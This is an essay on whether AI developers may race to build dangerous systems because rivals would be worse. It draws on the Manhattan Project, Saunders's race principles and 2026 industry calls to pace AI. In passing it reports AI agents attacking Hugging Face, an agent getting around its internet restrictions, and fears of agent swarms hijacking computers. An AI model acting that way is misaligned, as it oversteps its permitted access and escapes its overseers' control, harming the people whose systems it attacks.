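Compensatory responsibility is the duty to make up for the harm. Wisor remarks that companies seem to accept this duty implicitly, since those operating amid human rights abuses take care to advertise their community projects. Extinction would leave nobody to compensate, so an AI developer would have to compensate the people at risk while they are still alive.

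Wisor also agrees with a test that the philosophers Andrew Altman and Christopher Heath Wellman proposed for people who benefit from an unjust arrangement. The test requires that, over time, the beneficiaries' efforts weaken the arrangement more than their participation sustains it. Passing it is harder than being safer than one's rivals. A developer could have the best safeguards in the industry and still fail if its products and fundraising speed up the race more than its lobbying and example slow it down.

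### Bad faith, uncertainty and acts beyond excuse

Wisor accepts that many bad actors will use this excuse, and part of his answer is to look at their record. A good person could conceivably spend a lifetime doing bad things to keep worse people from doing them, while condemning the acts and compensating the victims, but most people aren't like that. When someone does the bad act repeatedly, outsiders have reason to doubt that the person takes the objections seriously, and the person has reason to fear that the work has corrupted them. The responsibilities also help expose bad faith, because a company that only wants the excuse is unlikely to lobby for rules that would take it away.

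Wisor also worries that the excuse may reward the wrong people. If respectable oil companies will work with a brutal regime whenever the alternative is a disreputable company, the regime has a reason to keep a disreputable company ready to take their place.

He also lists uncertainty as a difficulty, and his remarks about George, the chemist in Williams's example, suggest one way to reduce it. If only five people have the skills for the weapons job, George might reasonably hope to talk at least one of the others out of it. If dozens are equally qualified, and many are hard to reach or unlikely to listen, George does face the problem of worse actors. Frontier AI looks more like the smaller group, because a few companies lead the field and their chief executives answer one another in public. A developer in that position should try to persuade its rivals before treating their plans as fixed.

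Some acts may be so wrong that the threat of a worse actor can't excuse them. Wisor considers whether such acts, which lawyers call *mala in se* (wrong in themselves), are exceptions. If only consequences mattered, a person would have to commit a genocide to prevent another with one more victim, which is hard to believe. Building AI doesn't fit easily into this category, because the developer doesn't intend to kill anyone. But a developer that justifies its work by pointing to worse actors should be able to say what it would refuse to build even if a rival were about to build it. If there is nothing it would refuse, it is using the same reasoning that would require the genocide.

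### The Manhattan Project after the German threat

In 1939 the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb. German chemists had recently discovered fission, and Germany had taken over the uranium mines of Czechoslovakia. Szilard helped draft a warning to President Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed that August. Many of the scientists who later joined the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, shared his fear and thought that only an Allied bomb could deter Hitler from using one.

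In late November 1944 an American intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg and found the papers of the German physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. The papers convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, that Germany was nowhere near having a bomb. Its scientists had not even built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept looking for confirmation until the following spring, when Allied troops captured the last German experimental reactor and several leading physicists.

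Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, joined the Los Alamos laboratory with the British team early in 1944. In his 1985 essay "Leaving the Bomb Project", he recalled hearing Groves say over dinner that March that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had given up their bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he had to agree not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Historians usually describe him as the only scientist who left the project on moral grounds before the first test.

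Rotblat also described why others stayed. The most common reason was curiosity about whether their calculations were right, and these scientists thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some put the debate off further because they believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. A smaller group agreed the project should have stopped once the German danger had passed, but feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral scruples about the work and were content to let others decide how to use it.

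After Germany surrendered in May 1945, work on the atomic bomb sped up. Oppenheimer testified in 1954 that his staff at Los Alamos had never worked harder to save time than after the surrender. Robert Wilson, who led a division there, said much later that he couldn't understand why he hadn't walked away then, and that he knew of nobody who had suggested leaving.

On 17 July 1945, the day after the first test, Szilard and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition to President Truman. They wrote that they had worked on the bomb because they feared a German one, and that Germany's defeat had removed this danger. They asked Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless he had first published detailed surrender terms and Japan had refused them. The petition never reached him, and Groves looked for evidence of wrongdoing by Szilard.

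### Why projects outlive their reasons

The scientists who stayed to end the war with Japan had a serious reason, but it was different from the original one, which was to build the bomb before Germany did. Japan had no realistic prospect of an atomic bomb, so nobody could claim that an American bomb was needed to forestall a Japanese one. The new reason required a new decision and a new assessment of the alternatives. Most of the staff simply replaced the old reason with the new one and went on with the same work.

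Putting off the question also favoured continuing. Before the test, people could say there was no point in arguing about a weapon that might not work. The scientists could have influenced the decision most at that stage, by threatening to leave, but many of them thought it was too early to discuss. After the test, the weapon existed, and the army and the president would decide what to do with it.

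Secrecy made this worse because most of the people who learned about the German programme were not building the American one, so many scientists went on fearing a rival that intelligence officers had begun to discount. Nobody had the job of asking whether the project still had a reason to exist. Groves had orders to produce a bomb, and by 1945 he had about two billion dollars of spending to justify.

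Rotblat could see that his reason had lapsed because it was specifically the threat of a German bomb. Someone who had joined "because dangerous people may get it" would have found a new dangerous person in 1945, as Groves already had by March 1944.

### Saunders's principles for a race

William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years, on teams preparing for systems more intelligent than people. Saunders, in *Principles for the AGI Race*, imagines himself as a physicist in the 1940s and asks which rules would have kept him from serious error even if the people around him had misled him. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what a person can. He counts a developer as racing if it does something harmful because it thinks the world is better off if it wins than if someone else does, which covers anyone who relies on winning in the relative-safety argument. He proposes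 eight principles:

1. Seek the broadest legitimate authority you can get for a risky decision.
2. Don't impose serious risks on others without overwhelming evidence of a net benefit.
3. Have an exit strategy.
4. Keep accurate information about how close the race is.
5. Weigh how bad a rival's victory would be against the dangers of racing.
6. Make a serious attempt at the alternatives, including negotiation.
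7. Don't give power to people or institutions that nobody can hold to account.
8. Notice when you can no longer keep to your own principles.

On the second principle, Saunders thinks that benefits 1.1 times as large as the costs would not be enough, while ten times might be. For the careful developer in the simple example, the ratio is only two to one. To reach ten to one, its own system could carry a risk of no more than 3%, against 30% for its rivals', if these risks are all that count. Saunders also thinks a 1 in 1,000 chance of doom is probably too high, but unlike Compton he doesn't name a limit. He offers these numbers as rough estimates. The margin is wide because the developer may have miscalculated, and independent reviewers should check its calculations.

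Saunders's fourth principle warns against racing a competitor that may be close behind only because it copies the leader, and that might not overtake if the leader slowed down. He wants anyone who cites a Chinese threat to consult people who track actual data centre construction in China. On the sixth principle, he notes that a developer that never tries to negotiate guarantees that negotiation won't succeed, and that trying has little downside compared with racing.

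His own departure illustrates the eighth. When OpenAI was drafting its Preparedness Framework, he and others argued for a commitment not to release models at the highest risk levels, and OpenAI added one. He was still uneasy that the chief executive could overrule the safety advisers. He saw almost no serious effort to find alternatives to racing, lost trust in the leadership and resigned. He then learned that departing staff stood to lose millions of dollars in shares if they criticised the company. OpenAI later retreated from these terms under pressure.

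Resignation is a weak check on a company if the people most likely to object are the ones who leave. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026 and wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues". Every such departure warns the public, but it also removes someone who might have stopped a bad decision from inside. Rotblat's departure didn't warn anyone, because he had agreed to keep quiet.

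### When the permission runs out

A developer loses its permission to build when the facts that justified it no longer hold. The clearest case is when a rival stops, as Germany had effectively stopped trying to build an atomic bomb by 1944. A developer with an 18-month lead can spend a year on safety work and still finish first, so for that year it can't cite its rivals as a reason to hurry. The permission also weakens if the rivals become as careful as the developer, because it then matters much less who wins. And if governments or companies can agree on a halt that would hold, the developer can no longer argue that the technology is coming regardless.

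A developer can stop without closing the company. Saunders thinks it unrealistic to send everyone home. He suggests holding models at their current capability and moving the staff who were improving it to work on products and reliability. The company could keep some of its income this way, which weakens the objection that stopping would leave it with no money for safety research.

A useful stopping condition specifies an event outsiders could recognise, who decides whether it has happened, and what work would then stop. In his November essay, Amodei writes that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". He does not say what finding would change the company's mind, or name anyone outside it who could make that judgement. thezvi sees no explanation of why Amodei thinks he would recognise such a situation and act on it. The doubt is reasonable, because the people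 who would have to conclude that AI cannot be built safely have spent years and a great deal of money on the premise that it can.

### Soares on changing the circumstances

Nate Soares published *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He says he has no confident answer to whether someone may build a technology that threatens everybody because they would do it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who takes this on has a still greater responsibility to do everything in their power to "change the circumstances" that supposedly force them to build it.

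The risk formula supports him. In the simple example, joining lowers the risk by 4.5 percentage points, to 25.5%. If a lasting general halt would eliminate the remaining risk, then raising the chance of such a halt by 18 percentage points would reduce the risk by about as much as joining did. A company that puts nearly all its effort into the race rather than into ending it must think it could raise the chance of a halt by far less than that, and it should explain why.

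"Everything in your power" is too strong if taken literally, since a company that spent all its money on campaigning would soon have no products and less influence. But some of the most useful steps cost little, such as a chief executive saying plainly how dangerous he thinks the technology is. Soares complains that when Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in September whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans, Amodei turned to whether Coxon's resignation was mainly about Anthropic, and said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A year earlier, Amodei had put the chance of things going really badly at 25%. If he had changed his mind, it would have been worth explaining why.

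### The calls to slow down in 2026

According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*, Anthropic argued in June that the world should have the option to slow down or pause AI development, loosely modeled on arms-control agreements for intermediate-range missiles. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the software developer and blogger Manton (2026) found it hard to take this seriously from a company whose revenue would continue during a pause.

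In September, Amodei (2026) made a more urgent appeal in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, for two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and he feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could hijack computers across the whole internet.

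He proposed that companies allow embedded evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that they seek an understanding with authoritarian states. He wrote that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

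Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI had been discussing it for weeks, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Elon Musk also endorsed the idea, but said that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's first concern, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

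Governments were less receptive. Hindustan Times reports that President Trump answered that "whoever wins AI wins", and that his former adviser David Sacks said companies that wanted to slow down should do it themselves. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's *Global Times* called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. The charge had some basis, since Amodei wanted to keep tight controls on chip exports to China. Like the sanctions in Wisor's model, export controls make replacement harder but can also make the country under pressure less willing to join the agreement.

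### What the companies have done since

OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models in September after an agent got around its internet restrictions, and Reuters reported that the company had shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. By mid-November, OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 the same month. Both companies said they meant to pace their work rather than stop it, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол*.

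On 30 November Amodei said Anthropic would extend the six-week delay to its next training run if its security and alignment work was not good enough by January, and that smaller research projects would continue in the meantime. The company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* reports that Anthropic had found more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems, and that six METR researchers had had nearly the same access as employees since mid-October.

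These steps are real but small compared with what Amodei himself thinks is needed. He hoped for a delay of an extra year or two, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year. He also wants a law requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve its successor, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. Amodei can consistently support a law stricter than Anthropic's own practice, because the law would also bind its rivals. But the gap suggests that Anthropic is unwilling to attempt alone much of the restraint he thinks safety requires.

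#### The draft bill and the share offering

Anthropic's record on binding rules started poorly but improved in the autumn. In the leaked draft bill, the company had proposed overriding a good deal of state law. Anthony Cimino explained that some ideas, including those in the pacing essay, were too new to put into legal language, and that some members of Congress had deep reservations about a bill that left both state and federal regulation unconstrained. By the end of November, Amodei wanted any federal law mainly to set minimum standards, with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted regulators to be able to stop dangerous training and internal use as well as releases. thezvi strongly agrees that federal law should set a minimum. The Center for AI Safety remains suspicious and alleges that Anthropic has tried to weaken state bills while publicly supporting oversight.

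The share offering is harder to reconcile with the appeal. Altman said in September that it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", though OpenAI had already indicated that it probably wouldn't be ready before 2027. Anthropic went ahead in November. Its public benefit structure lets directors put safety before profit, and the company warned investors that it would have to balance the two. But it now has many more shareholders who would lose money if it stopped, and employees can see the price of their shares every day. Anyone at Anthropic who concludes that the company's reason for building no longer holds will have to persuade people who have much more to lose than the Los Alamos scientists did.

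Anthropic has also done something that resembles Wisor's compensation. According to Mowshowitz, the list of costly choices Amodei gave Calvin includes a recent contribution of 5% in stock to a public benefit fund. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have complied with AI regulation. Liability is the better restraint, because a fund that holds Anthropic's shares gains when the company does well, which gives its beneficiaries a financial interest in the race.

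#### Talks in December

At the start of December, days after Zarkesh's letter, the companies were still exchanging proposals. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI had suggested other companies also publish how well their base models predict text, so that the industry could use this measure to track and limit the pace of progress. He expected some joint guardrails. Companies can't agree to limit the pace without a shared way to measure it, but OpenAI's proposal does not itself set a limit.

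Competitors that agree to slow down may break antitrust rules. In September, Amodei asked for a waiver to let them talk. A new Congress with a Democratic majority may be more willing to legislate from January, but Trump can veto its bills.

### How supporters and critics read the record

Anthropic's defenders can point to sacrifices it made before any rival agreed to match them. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google, meanwhile, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google may have planned those releases long before, so they are weak evidence of how it would respond to a longer pause. But they show that one company's restraint did not quickly slow the others.

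Critics disagree about what the company has got wrong. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei would give regulators a kill switch without explaining who would hold them accountable, and that rules written with the leading laboratories would protect those laboratories from new competitors. Hindustan Times argued in September that none of the proposals would seriously hurt Anthropic commercially, because its models were already good enough for most business customers. A slowdown might even help Anthropic if it also held back the makers of cheaper open models.

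A proposal can be good even if it benefits its author, and regulatory responsibility in Wisor's sense doesn't require a company to lose money. But because the proposal serves Anthropic's interests, it is weaker evidence of the company's sincerity, and limits that would put Anthropic at a disadvantage deserve more weight. The 60 to 90 days would be such a limit if the company is as close to self-improving AI as it says.

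Kim argues in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that the problem is that nobody wants to slow down first. Anthropic did go first in promising access to evaluators, and OpenAI matched it within days, though thezvi finds that neither company has given the full access it promised. Anthropic has also slowed its training a little and waited to see whether its rivals follow. If none do, it can extend the delay and lose more of its lead, or conclude that going first doesn't work. It would be better for Anthropic to say now how its decision will depend on its rivals' responses, because by January it will have a new model to train and strong reasons to start.

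### A checklist for a developer that relies on the argument

- It says openly that a general halt would be better, if it believes so. Saying that the technology is risky is not enough. The developer should say whether it would want everyone to stop if everyone could, and its executives should give the same answer to investors and legislators.
- It supports binding limits on itself. The limits should cover training and internal use as well as products, and the developer should support them in actual bills, including bills that would cost it money.
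- It names its stopping conditions. It says which events would end its reason for building, such as a rival's verified halt or a lead above a stated length, and what work would then stop. It does this in advance, and it treats any new reason for continuing as a new decision.
- It accepts outside checks. People with no stake in the company can see its evidence about its own safety and about how close its rivals are, publish what they find, and say whether a stopping condition has been met.
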